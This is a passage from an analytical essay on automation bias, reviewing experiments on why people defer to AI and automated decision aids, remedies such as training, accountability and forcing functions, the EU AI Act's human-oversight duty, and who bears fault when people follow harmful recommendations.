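Jovchevski and colleagues reply first that a person's self-confidence may affect how much she trusts a system but does not change how good the system is. They conclude that diagnosing overtrust or the resulting bias does not require considering the person's self-confidence.

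This is right about overtrust but doesn't settle whether the person should have deferred. Even a doctor whose trust in a program exactly matches its accuracy has to compare that accuracy with her own, and her confidence may be the only evidence she has of her own accuracy. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to defer, but only when it is justified.

Jovchevski and colleagues also reply with an example. A loan officer assesses a small-business applicant whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. He judges the applicant likely to be creditworthy but rates his confidence at only two out of four. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with gig-economy incomes, but he defers to it because it has generally been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that if his decision proves wrong, it is fair to call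 it biased, because he knew of a reason not to trust the system in this case.

The example shows that low confidence does not automatically excuse the officer. He relies on the system's general record despite having specific information suggesting that the record may not apply. That is a mistake in reasoning even if the applicant later defaults with another lender and the officer's decision turns out to be correct. The condition "if his decision proves to be incorrect" is therefore unnecessary, and it makes the argument seem to depend on a bad outcome.

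However, knowing about the gap in the data is not enough reason for the officer to overrule the system. If he is right about 60% of the time when he feels this unsure, and the system's accuracy drops from 90% on ordinary applicants to 65% on those with gig-economy incomes, the system is still the better guide. If its accuracy dropped to 50%, he should go with his own judgement. He was at fault for not asking how much the gap mattered, though a more careful officer might have asked and still deferred.

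The reply also does little to support the pathology example. The loan officer knew of a weakness in the aid that applied to the case, but nothing suggests that the experts who abandoned correct estimates knew of a weakness in their program that applied to those images. Their new answers were wrong, but that doesn't show that they had reason to distrust the program when they changed them. And if changing an answer were as likely to help as to hurt, chance could easily produce the split of 38 harmful changes to 29 helpful ones.

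Jovchevski and colleagues have a stronger answer to the sceptic in the trust game, which they also cite. Many players who called a partner "very likely" to defect still followed the AI. These players had expressed a firm view of the partner, but they may still have lacked confidence in their own ability to read partners, so the sceptic's objection is not fully answered. Asking participants, before any advice appears, how often they expect such judgements to be right would address most of it.

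### How to tell authority from salience

If people defer only to save effort, deference should mostly disappear once the evidence is as easy to see as the recommendation, but if they defer to authority, some of it should remain. Skitka's scenario studies don't show which account is right, because she gave students reliability figures, which were a better basis for judging the computer than its reputation. With those figures available, both accounts would predict the lack of bias she found.

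The lie-detection experiment separates the accounts better. Telling participants the true quality of a poor adviser restored their performance, although it gave them no new evidence about the transcripts. Their beliefs about the adviser must therefore have caused at least part of the drop in performance. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the experts' errors larger when they followed wrong advice, but not more frequent. This fits poorly with an account based purely on saving effort, since people would then be expected to defer more often when time is short.

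Researchers can also test authority by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. The label had a large effect in the trust game, but in the study of public-sector decisions described earlier, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers describe the two advisers. One participant might take "an expert" to mean a professor, and another might think of a salesman. Schreck and colleagues cite work by Hou and Jung in which changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm produced opposite results.

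Calling something an AI or a machine can also fail to raise trust, or even lower it. Pearson (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool recommended different routes. As perceived risk rose, participants trusted the human more. As their workload rose, they trusted the tool less, even though busy people would seem to gain the most from handing over the decision. But these findings are about trust, and people under pressure may follow a tool without trusting it.

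PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes economic games in which people became defensive when they knew an AI was involved in the other player's decisions. Customising the AI to act more like that player did not help. The AI in these games acted for someone whose interests differed from the participant's, whereas in the game Klingbeil's team used, it advised the participant. People may think an AI is good at predicting others without thinking it will treat them fairly, so its authority as an adviser may not carry over to other roles.

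A more decisive experiment would vary both the label on the advice and the effort needed to check it. Some participants would see the contrary evidence beside the recommendation, and others would have to open another screen to find it. Half of each group would believe that the advice came from an AI and half that it came from a human of stated experience, with no accuracy figures for either. If the AI label increased deference only when the evidence was on another screen, it would be working mainly by discouraging people from checking. If it increased deference just as much when the evidence was beside the recommendation, people would be giving the AI's advice more weight than evidence they could see.

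## Shared responsibility, and what reduces deference

People often work less hard in groups than they would alone, because each can leave part of the job to the others. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it may also happen when the other member of the group is a machine. On this third account of automation bias, a pilot who can see the gauges and doesn't especially trust the computer may still check them less, because she regards monitoring as shared work.

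The comparison is based on experiments with human groups. Skitka cites one by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did when working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much like waiting for a gauge to turn red.

After her first flying experiment, Skitka asked the students who had an aid whether it "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map markers. Agreement correlated with both commission errors (0.66) and omission errors (0.44), and it accounted for over 40% of the variation in commission errors between students. Believing that the aid improved one's accuracy had a slightly weaker correlation with commission errors (0.59).

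Both correlations fit shared responsibility, but they come from the same post-session questionnaire as the 0.59, so they don't show what caused the errors either. If people err because they leave monitoring to the aid, the link should be strongest for omission errors. It was weaker for those errors, though with 39 students the difference could be chance.

Sharing work with a decision aid isn't a mistake in itself, since an aid that saved no one any work would be of little use. It becomes a mistake when a person also relies on the aid to catch its own errors, the one part of the job it can't do.

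### Adding a second person

A human colleague might compensate for automation bias or add to it, and Skitka gave reasons to expect either. Two people have twice as many chances to notice a problem, and psychologist Robert Zajonc had argued that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do, which should help someone already inclined to monitor. But a colleague can also be a distraction, or another person to leave the monitoring to.

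Skitka recruited 144 students for the flying task, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. All had the monitoring aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives over four trials. In each pair, the pilot followed the moving target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared the duty to monitor and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, meant to simulate a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

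On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the study in 2000, found no significant difference between crews and people working alone in either kind of error.

The data don't establish that pairs and individuals were "equally likely" to miss events. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, and a pair would miss about 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85. The experiment was large enough to detect a benefit of that size. But with 48 crews of each kind, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.7 errors in either direction, so pairs may have been moderately better or worse than individuals.

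The members of each pair had little chance to act as independent checkers. They saw the same directive on the same display, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to look up from the arithmetic and tell the pilot. The result applies best where a colleague shares the screen and has other work to do, which is fairly common in cockpits and hospitals.

Researchers at NASA Ames ran a companion simulation with professional pilots, which Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. All the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the study could not by itself show how much the second pilot helped. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews too, so a trained colleague evidently doesn't eliminate it, though one may still reduce it.

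### Telling people to check

Skitka also tested three kinds of training on the student crews, again telling everyone that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map could not. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives, and a second learned that they had to. The third also had to check them, and learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to prevent them.

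| Training | Wrong directives obeyed, out of six | Standard deviation | Share obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants could verify directives | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| Participants must verify directives | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Participants must verify, and learned about both errors | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

The crews who learned about the errors obeyed a third fewer wrong directives than those with the normal training. They still obeyed more than two in five, even though they had heard about this mistake shortly beforehand. None of the training significantly reduced omission errors.

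Skitka reports that this lesson about errors worked better than both of the other kinds of training, but her figures support only the comparison with normal training. With 32 crews in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between normal training (3.84 errors) and the lesson (2.59). The gap between a firm order to check (3.31) and the lesson is less certain, with a rough 95% range from −0.2 to 1.6 errors, so the lesson may have done little more than the order. Her *F* value for the effect of training, 12.80, is also suspiciously large, since the averages and standard deviations in the table imply about 3.8. Even 3.8 is above the significance threshold of about 3.1, so her finding that training mattered still holds.

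Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but it had no significant effect. Because it appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, crews could not use it to tell which ones to doubt, and they may soon have read it as part of the message. It also could not appear when the aid failed to announce an event.

That limitation may explain why the training helped with only one kind of error. A directive can remind a trained person to apply the lesson and check the gauge, but she gets no reminder when the aid is silent. To avoid omission errors, she has to keep watching throughout the session, which is the effort the aid was supposed to save her.

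Drivers provide some evidence from outside the laboratory, although they supervise an automated system instead of weighing its recommendations. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to update their software. The update made the alerts more prominent and could eventually suspend the steering feature for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. It came with optional written notes and no training. American regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later, and in November 2024 Kahn and colleagues still considered its effectiveness unclear.

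The threat of suspension differs from a reminder because it attaches a consequence to not watching. Experiments on accountability test that idea more directly.

### Having to answer for the result

In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what participants were accountable for. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for their accuracy than when they were accountable only for how well they tracked a moving target, or for nothing.

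This is the best result for any remedy in this line of research because it includes omission errors, which training and prompts left unchanged. Skitka and her colleagues argued that this happens because people who expect to justify a decision think in a more complex and self-critical way beforehand. The tracking group also expected scrutiny, but scrutiny of their tracking gave them no reason to watch the gauges. Similarly, radiologists judged mainly by how many scans they read in an hour could have little reason to check a decision aid's advice.

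Accountability has been less effective with professional pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), which gave the term its standard definition, found that making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, although those who said they felt accountable checked more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors.

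One explanation is that pilots already answer for passengers' lives, so an experimenter can add little to their accountability. Students start with almost none, so an experimenter can raise theirs more. The pilots' own sense of accountability is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign it. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case urging other pilots to feel responsible might not change their behavior.

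A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountable students may have checked the worse aid more carefully, but the difference would also have disappeared if they had done worse with the better aid.

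### Deferring to protect oneself

Accountability can also make people defer more, if they expect to be blamed only when they disagree with the system. The Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted the risk scores but preferred to use them were protecting themselves from such blame. Jovchevski and colleagues give a medical example from Pozzi's work on NarxCare, an American system that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. A physician who prescribes outside its recommendations may become known as an "overprescriber" and could lose her licence.

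Suppose such a physician is 90% sure that a patient in pain needs a drug the system advises against. She can still find it safer for herself to comply. If she prescribes the drug and the patient comes to harm, the record will show that she ignored a warning, but if she refuses and the patient suffers needlessly, it will show that she followed the recommendation.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard this kind of deference as troubling, but because it comes from the institution's incentives, they don't classify it as automation bias. The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Teaching the physician about automation bias wouldn't help, because she already distrusts the score, and neither would showing her the contrary evidence, because she has already seen it.

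A judge who follows a risk score may be deferring to it or protecting herself, and observers can't easily tell which because the final decision looks the same. They could ask her, after she has seen the score, for a confidential judgement that won't affect her record. If she privately considers a defendant low-risk but officially follows a high score, she is protecting herself. If the score has changed her private judgement as well, she is deferring to it.

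An organisation can create this incentive without meaning to. Jovchevski and colleagues describe workplaces where staff must write a lengthy justification whenever they depart from a recommendation but need none when they accept it. The staff keep the authority to decide, but each disagreement takes time and exposes them to criticism. In the 2000 experiment, by contrast, the participants who did better had to answer for their accuracy whether or not they had followed the aid. To get the same benefit, an organisation would have to examine some accepted recommendations too.

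The boundary may also blur over time. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who rarely exercise independent judgement can lose the skill and confidence to do so. A physician who at first complied against her better judgement might, after some years, have no firm judgement of her own to weigh against the score.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) summarises an influential test of three versions by Buçinca and colleagues. One had people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another slowed the process down, and the third let people choose whether and when to see the recommendation.

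These devices reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. People who dislike a safeguard may look for ways around it, and software companies have a reason to remove features their customers complain about.

Deciding before seeing the advice also protects people less once it appears. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists who had already made their own reading still abandoned about a third of their correct impressions after seeing an altered AI rating.

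Ashktorab and colleagues tried forcing functions in a task where people write with a language model. Thirty-four participants each completed eight tasks, editing the model's answers to employees' questions about matters such as benefits, with a reference document to check against. Some of the answers contained hallucinations, statements the document did not support.

The forcing functions improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations, though with only 34 participants the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants who reached a correct answer by thinking first often added the model's response to it, even when the two conflicted. For example, a reply about how many weeks of leave a new parent gets could include two different figures. People choosing between two diagnoses can't defer in this way.

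### Explanations and warnings of doubt

Explaining a system's recommendations does not seem to reliably help people find mistakes in its reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that explanations do not systematically make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and that in work by Vered and colleagues they sometimes made people more likely to accept them. Ashktorab and colleagues likewise find little evidence that more transparency leads people to trust a system to the right degree.

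A system can usually produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If both explanations sound plausible, they raise the user's confidence in both answers without helping the user tell which is right. This happened to the dermatologists who gave up correct answers because a cited source seemed to support the system's mistake.

Telling users when the system is unsure should be more useful, because this varies from case to case. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias tends to increase when users have no case-by-case feedback about the system's confidence. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which information about uncertainty made people productively more sceptical and reduced their overreliance.

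Suppose an aid is wrong in six cases out of 100 and marks 15 cases as doubtful, including five of the six mistakes. A person who thoroughly checks only those 15 could catch most of the errors with about a seventh of the effort of checking everything. But the sixth mistake becomes harder to catch, because the absence of a mark now suggests that a case is safe, as it did with the unmarked mammograms. The method also fails if the system's confidence has little to do with its accuracy, as with the quiz-playing AI that was 90% sure of "Willy Wonka".

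### Questions and counter-reasons

Jovchevski and colleagues favour two tools that would make recommendations harder to accept without thought. The first, which they call a reflection machine, is a program that prompts the user with questions about the recommendation. In a hospital, the questions might cover why the system suggested a diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms and whether anything about the patient is unusual. The user has to engage with these questions before acting.

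A critic might object that a reflection machine is one more machine to defer to. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that it mostly asks questions, so it gives people no facts to accept uncritically. Their examples weaken this reply, because they also want the program to highlight inconsistent data and unusual patients, and it can be wrong about both. Even a neutral question can mislead if the program asks it mainly about certain diagnoses, because users will learn to treat the question as a sign of trouble.

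Users might also answer the questions mechanically, as people do when they tick a box to say they have read a contract. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that unpredictable follow-up questions could reduce it. They also acknowledge that the tool is unsuitable when people have only seconds to decide, and that a user and a conversational program might slowly adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the user.

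The other tool presents reasons against the recommendation, which its designers, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, call defeaters. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the basis for the recommendation, for example by warning that a scan is poor. A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different conclusion. If the system diagnoses condition A, it might display blood results more typical of condition B.

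Existing evidence better supports rebutting defeaters, which put contrary information beside the recommendation so that a busy doctor doesn't have to search for it. Skitka's scenario studies found no general preference for the computer when participants could see both the recommendation and the contrary information, but those participants were students who had also been told how reliable each source was. A doctor who sees a diagnosis of A and blood results that suggest B still has to decide how much weight to give each. A system that can weigh the blood results properly should already have taken them into account, so the display helps most when the doctor has information that the system lacks.

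Too many defeaters would leave the doctor to solve the whole problem herself or teach her to dismiss them. Jovchevski and two colleagues, including Buijsman, leave the right number to further research. They cite early work suggesting that reflection tools can strengthen critical thinking, but their case for both tools is largely philosophical. A convincing trial would compare how many wrong recommendations people accept, and how many right ones they reject, with and without the tools.

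### What the EU asks of overseers

European law relies heavily on one of these remedies, awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Its provision on automation bias, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires that the system be provided to users in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. This applies particularly to decision aids, meaning systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

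The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026, moved the deadline days beforehand. The new dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets them out, cover the whole part of the Act that contains Article 14:

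- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review

Skitka's crew study tested a duty similar to the one in Article 14 but more demanding. Her students heard about both errors, learned how to avoid them and had orders to check every directive, and they started work within minutes. They obeyed fewer wrong directives than the students with normal training but missed about as many unannounced events. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, perhaps for years, and awareness has not been shown to help when a system fails to give an alert.

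*Automation bias in the AI Act* also raises a legal objection. The Act makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for making people aware of automation bias, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it also contribute to the bias. An employer who gives staff 20 seconds per case can make any warning from the provider ineffective. The paper also questions whether regulators could easily enforce this duty. An inspector can confirm that a manual mentions automation bias, but that reveals little about whether hospital staff catch wrong recommendations.

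Article 14 may do more good by also requiring that overseers can understand the system's capabilities and limits and watch for malfunctions. Understanding the limits has some experimental support, since a poor adviser in the lie-detection study stopped reducing participants' accuracy once they knew how poor it was. Unlike a general warning about human nature, knowing that a program performs poorly on dense breast tissue gives a radiologist a specific reason to look harder at some scans.

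For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Article also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. If each person independently accepted half of the false matches, only a quarter would get through. Separate confirmation could well work better than pairing did in Skitka's study, where the two people shared a screen and a task. But both people would still start from the same suggested match, and each would know that someone else was checking it.

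## Following harmful recommendations, and who is at fault

People might defer less when following a recommendation would wrong or injure someone else, and four groups of experiments have put participants in that position. Those who followed the advice may have done so because of automation bias, because it suited their own interests, or because they had no better information.

### Moral advice from a dubious source

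In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked American adults to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better applicant but felt obliged to the friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official with one place to fill on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told each participant either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not. Nobody would learn whether the participant had followed the advice.

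Participants marked their choice on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), and the researchers counted any score below 50 as a decision for the friend. Across three experiments, 1,593 people passed a comprehension check. Only the description of the adviser changed.

| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Difference |
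|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% | 20 points |
| AI modelled on impartial people | 20% | 34% | 14 points |
| AI with an unknown basis for its advice | 21% | 32% | 11 points |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | −1 point |
| AI modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 21 points |

Participants ignored the human convict, but an AI that imitated convicts influenced them about as much as an impartial person did. The comparison is flawed because the researchers ran the AI version first and the human version afterwards instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. The group with the human convict contained more men, although adjusting for sex and several other traits changed the result little. The human convict was also only one person, who may have had peculiar views, while an algorithm modelled on many convicts might average some of those views out.

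Self-interest explains little of this result, because everyone received a fixed $1.25 and the friend was imaginary. Someone who wanted to help the friend might have used the advice as an excuse, but then only advice that permitted favouring the friend should have made a difference. Nobody in these experiments decided without advice, but the people who ignored the convict provide a rough baseline of 27% or 28% favouring the friend. With advice from the AI modelled on convicts, the share rose to 36% when the advice permitted favouring the friend and fell to 15% when it didn't.

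The possibility that participants had nothing better to go on is harder to rule out. No instrument shows whether friendship should outweigh duty, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that following the advice may have relieved people of a burdensome choice. But participants had a reason to discount advice based on convicts' judgements, and they did so only when the adviser was human. This looks like misplaced trust in the machine, though not a general preference for machines, because the impartial person's advice had at least as much effect as the corresponding AI's.

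About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, while more than half thought that most other participants would not. This makes *Robots in the moral loop* hard to interpret. In that field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, but people who had been swayed might well have said the same.

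### When the harmful choice pays

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), by the same three researchers, used online experiments to test whether people would correct a machine's unethical decisions. Participants who could correct the machine took advantage of its bad decisions instead. In the reverse arrangement, participants made similar decisions whether a machine or another person could correct them.

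Someone who exploits a machine's bad decision has at least noticed what she could gain from it. She isn't relying on the machine instead of looking for herself, and she need not think its judgement is better than hers. Self-interest is enough to explain her approval, and the harm might have happened even if she had understood the decision perfectly. In an organisation's records, though, her approval would look the same as that of an employee who trusted the system too much.

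One way to distinguish deference from excuse-seeking is to test advice in opposite directions. A deferential person should follow either kind, whereas someone looking for an excuse should follow only the advice that suits them. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, but advice promoting honesty did not make them more honest. The results were the same whether the advice came from an AI or a person, and whether or not participants were told which.

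Some participants may have been honest to begin with, leaving the honest advice little to improve. Even so, the asymmetry is better explained by participants using the advice as an excuse than by deference to it. It also differs from the friendship dilemma, where the AI moved people in both directions. Warning people that machines make mistakes would do little to solve this problem. An employer would need to remove the overseer's stake in the outcome or check what she approves. Based on the partners-in-crime experiments, Krügel and colleagues favour having the person make the decision and the machine check it instead.

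### Racially biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations. They controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affinity-group memberships to suggest that candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI with no racial preference, and others received recommendations from one that favoured a particular group.

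People who worked alone or with a neutral AI chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. According to Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, those who worked alone chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7%. When the AI favoured white candidates, in line with common stereotypes about race and status, people chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

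The figures are nearly identical, so prejudice is unlikely to explain most of the shift. If people had only used the AI's recommendations as an excuse to act on a preference for white candidates, the recommendations should have had less effect when they favoured others. Participants also had no obvious personal interest in which stranger got the job.

However, the participants had very little other information to choose by. When two candidates are equally qualified, picking the one the AI recommends is a natural way to break the tie, and nothing in either résumé shows that the choice is wrong. The bias is visible only across many choices, and each participant dealt with about three scenarios on average (1,526 in total), which is hardly enough to notice that a system favours one race. The experiment shows convincingly that a biased system can lead people who aren't biased when they choose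 alone to make biased hiring choices, but it is weaker evidence that they neglected something they should have seen.

Wilson and colleagues report that, in some circumstances, the AI's recommendations could affect even people who thought them poor or unimportant. Taking an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before seeing the recommendations could make people 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotypes. The test may have prompted them to think about race beforehand. That gain is modest compared with a shift from about 50% to 90%.

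### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were operating a military drone. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike can cause. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

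In each of 12 trials, participants saw a series of eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot that had described itself as fallible gave its opinion, agreeing with the participant in half of the trials regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants then identified the target again, heard the robot's reaction and decided whether to fire a missile.

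| | First experiment (135 students) | Second experiment (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Fired or withdrew against their own first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

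The trials in which the robot agreed serve as the comparison, and they show that people rarely changed their minds unprompted. Since the robot's opinions were random, following them could only make people less accurate on average. By arithmetic on the first experiment's figures, participants who had been right gave up the correct answer in about 53% of disagreements, while those who had been wrong switched in about 72%. (The 41.3% in the second experiment seems too low. Random disagreement and the reported rate of switching should have left accuracy at about 45% or a little higher.)

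Participants were paid the same whatever they chose, so self-interest is not a plausible explanation. A much more plausible one is that they lacked better information, because the symbol had disappeared and they had only their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second.

Participants could in principle have inferred that the robot was guessing from how often it disagreed with them. In the earlier calculation for two sources with independent errors, the chance of a disagreement, *a*(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *a*), equals one half only if *a* or *g* is one half, so when two such judges disagree half the time, at least one of them is guessing. The participants were right well over half the time, so the robot was the one guessing. But they received no feedback on their accuracy, and a person who thought she was guessing would have reason to switch to the robot's answer. In the second experiment,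 participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

Participants also had little to judge the robot by, since there were only 12 trials. If a robot is right 90% of the time and a person is right 72% of the time, there is about a one-in-six chance that they will disagree in at least six of 12 trials. Most participants who switched their answer were unsure to begin with. In the first experiment, those who switched had an average initial confidence of about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer.

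Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI in such decisions. Participants did trust this robot more than it deserved, and those who thought it more intelligent switched more often. It is less clear whether they showed automation bias, because they could no longer check the evidence. At most, some may have shown the strong form by overruling a memory they had good reason to trust. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show that people would have resisted a person who disagreed with them as often as the robot did.

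The prospect of killing made some difference. In both experiments, participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to an AI's advice to harm than to its advice to refrain. They also warn that their task did not resemble real military targeting, and they did not draw any of their samples from people trained to do it. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

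### Failing to check as negligence

A person who follows a harmful recommendation can contribute to the harm without being at fault for it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that fault depends on what the person did with evidence against the recommendation. They regard weak automation bias, where the person never consults that evidence, as negligence when the stakes are high.

They argue that the evidence was within her reach and that her role required her to check it. By failing to do so, she exposed other people to a risk she could have avoided. She meant no harm, but they hold her culpable because she ought to have known better.

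A pharmacist who accepts a recommended dose without opening the patient's allergy record is negligent if the record is one click away and checking it is part of her job.

The main objection is that employers and designers often decide how much checking is possible. If a hospital gives the pharmacist ten seconds per prescription, or the record takes several minutes to load, the first premise fails, as Jovchevski and colleagues accept. The objection therefore limits the argument but does not refute it. In such cases, responsibility passes to whoever set the pace or bought the software.

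A person who screens a few equally good candidates, as in the hiring experiment, can't easily detect a racial pattern, but an employer with records of thousands of recommendations can. The company that built the system could also have tested it before selling it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says that people have agency, but that she doesn't want "to place all the responsibility on people using AI", because the scientists who build these systems know the risks.

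Blaming the employer doesn't always clear the individual. Suppose the pharmacist can't check properly but signs a form saying that she did. She has misled anyone who relies on her signature, even though she isn't negligent for missing checks she couldn't do. She could at least have reported that the checks weren't happening, if her employer gave her a safe way to do so.

### Whether deference compromises autonomy

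In strong automation bias, a person looks at the evidence but defers to the decision aid despite it, so negligence doesn't describe the behavior well. Jovchevski and colleagues argue instead that deferring in this way interferes with her autonomy, her ability to act on her own beliefs and values. They offer three arguments, based on different ideas of what autonomy requires.

One argument appeals to consistency. On many accounts of autonomy, a person does not govern herself if she acts on beliefs she could easily see are incompatible. Suppose a radiologist's software labels a lung nodule benign. She sees that the nodule's edges are irregular, knows that the patient has smoked heavily, and judges that it probably isn't benign. But she discharges the patient without follow-up because she thinks the system knows better. Jovchevski and colleagues see a mismatch between her belief and her action.

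The example doesn't clearly show one. The radiologist can believe that the signs she noticed point to cancer and also that the software, which examined the same scan, is more likely to be right. Those beliefs are compatible, and together they may lead her to conclude that the nodule is benign. If she still thinks it is probably malignant after taking the software into account, following its advice means acting against her own judgement, but then she hasn't really accepted the software's judgement as better. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the argument doesn't cover people who are unsure of themselves and trust the system more.

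One view is that a belief is a person's own only if she can revise it when the evidence changes. Evidence against one recommendation needn't lower her trust in a decision aid, since even a good aid makes mistakes. But if she repeatedly abandons correct judgements for wrong recommendations and her trust never falls, she may no longer be exercising her capacity to revise beliefs.

This argument is more persuasive, but it applies only to a history of decisions, not to a single one. It also holds only if she finds out about the errors. Holbrook's participants never learned which answers were right, so their steady deference doesn't show that they were unable to revise their trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a threshold beyond which continued deference becomes hard to justify, but don't say where it lies.

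Jovchevski and colleagues argue, finally, that to act autonomously, a person must regard herself as having the standing to decide. Someone who sees good evidence against a recommendation and still follows it may have lost that attitude, often because her workplace discourages disagreement and gives her little practice at judging for herself. The system's reputation for objectivity adds to the pressure to defer. They cite a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues in which 84 students judged identical reasoning to be more objective and rational when it came from a computer than from a person.

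One objection is that people often defer to experts without losing their autonomy. A patient who takes her surgeon's advice over her own view can still regard the decision as hers. The argument is stronger for someone who has lost confidence after years of discouragement, but she is also harder to blame. If her employer has undermined the confidence she needs to decide for herself, the employer bears much of the fault for what she fails to do.

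### The duty to exercise judgement

Jovchevski and colleagues' other charge is about the people whom a decision affects. It draws on an objection to autonomous weapons, which holds that letting a machine decide whom to kill disrespects human dignity because the machine can't appreciate the value of a life. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Decisions that may kill people or gravely harm them should not be left entirely to machines.
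2. Organisations keep a person involved in such decisions so that someone exercises moral judgement and can answer for the result.
3. To answer for it, she must be able to justify the decision with reasons that bear on the particular case.
4. If she defers despite contrary evidence, her justification is only that the system has usually been reliable.

A person who approves a machine's recommendation without considering the victim has not done her job. Jovchevski and colleagues think the resulting error is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide. She was supposed to ensure that someone considered the victim, and her approval gives the false impression that someone did.

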